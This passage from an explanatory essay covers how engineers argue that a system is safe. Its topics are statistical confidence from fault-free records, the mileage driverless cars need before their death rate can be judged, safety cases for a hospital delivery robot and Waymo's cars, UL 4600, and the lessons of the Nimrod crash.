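For the next 1,000 missions, the worst rate is about 1 in 1,400, which gives a 97% chance of another clean run. If the engineers had started with 50% confidence in perfection, the chance would be about 83%. Both are much better than the even chance given by Littlewood and Strigini's rule of thumb, which uses only the record. But the 1,000 missions may not make the engineers more confident that the robot has no faults at all. In the worst case, any fault is so rare that the missions provide no evidence against it,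 and their confidence stays at 90%.

All of this depends on the 90%, which is difficult to justify. Ideally, engineers would count how many similar systems with similar proofs turned out to be faultless, but a system that hasn't failed yet may still have faults. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed testing the theory by experiment. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems are a reason for caution. The 90% has to cover everything from the specification to the wheels, and a proof usually covers only part of that.

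### Driverless cars and software updates

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that a driverless car's software can't be expected to be free of faults, because it uses imperfect machine learning for a complicated task and has already been involved in deaths.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore replace perfection with a very low death rate. Suppose a company is 90% confident before road testing that its cars will cause 100 times fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. It then needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers, instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If it starts with only 10% confidence, it needs 476 million. (Here, unlike in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, 95% confidence is the probability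 that the claim is true, given the starting assumptions.)

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the starting confidence could come from a simple safety system that brings the car to a stop, which engineers could verify by conventional methods. This verification would be good evidence about some dangers, but stopping on a freeway can create others. A death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, or about one death in 9 billion miles, is also very ambitious. Waymo's 271 million miles probably include two or three fatal crashes, though other drivers may have caused them.

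A company can't solve the problem by starting with an optimistic belief, because deaths count heavily against that belief. Suppose the company wants to show that its cars' death rate is 20% below that of human drivers, and 43 people have died. By the conventional calculation, 5 billion miles would be enough. The conservative method requires 79 billion if the company starts with 90% confidence in the ambitious target. The deaths make that target hard to believe, and the company has given no reason to believe in a rate between the target and the one it wants to show.

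The method can also handle software updates, which are a problem for any long record. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the company is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it must drive the new version another 19 million miles without a death to make the same claim about it. If the company is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, because more evidence about the old version can't show whether the update introduced a fault. A proof that the update leaves the car's emergency stop unchanged could provide some of the missing confidence.

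Companies also have to expose people to some risk while they collect the evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a proposal to limit that risk by releasing cars in stages. A small fleet drives first, and the company adds more cars as the fleet's record supports stronger predictions.

### Safety cases

A hospital considering the delivery robot might have a proof, some braking measurements, the results of trials and a record from other hospitals. A safety case is a structured argument that uses such evidence to support a claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Part of one for the delivery robot might look like this:

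| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never touches anyone while moving, if it brakes at 2 m/s² or better and people approach at no more than 1.5 m/s | The passive safety theorem | A mistake in the model |
| It brakes that well on this ward | Measurements on wet and dry floors | Worn wheels or a new floor polish |
| People on this ward approach at no more than 1.5 m/s | Observations of staff and visitors | An emergency that makes staff run |
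| Its software obeys the distance test | A runtime monitor and tests | A software update |
| People rarely trip over it when it stops | Trials and records from other wards | A ward with more patients on crutches |

Writing the argument out shows what each piece of evidence contributes. A million incident-free deliveries at other hospitals wouldn't replace the braking measurements if those hospitals had carpet. The theorem doesn't cover people tripping.

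Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) explains how the company argues that its cars don't pose an unreasonable risk. Waymo considers hazards that come from the design of the hardware and software, from the way the car drives and from running the service. It also assesses whether the argument and evidence are credible, and expects to revise the safety case as the cars and their surroundings change. The paper doesn't contain the complete case for any version of the software, so outsiders can't use it to check whether a particular release was ready.

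UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, makes the safety case its central requirement. It lists topics that the case has to address and calls for independent assessment, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or specify which technology to use. Companies are also expected to keep measuring whether the claims in the case are still true. If a company claims that its cars stop for school buses, each bus that a car illegally passes is evidence against the claim, even if nobody is hurt.

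Critics object that people can write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, completed the year before, had failed to deal properly with the fire hazard. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because people assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years was "safe anyway".

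Nancy Leveson, the critic of Fetzer quoted earlier, argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases that the task of showing that a system is safe makes engineers tend to look for evidence that it is and pay less attention to other evidence. She argued that they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases".

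Independent assessment helps only if the assessors can change the decision. Having an independent adviser wasn't enough for the Nimrod's safety case. For the delivery robot, the hospital could pay someone outside the project to search the ward for a patch of floor where the robot can't brake at 2 metres per second squared, and agree beforehand to keep the robot off the ward if that person finds one.
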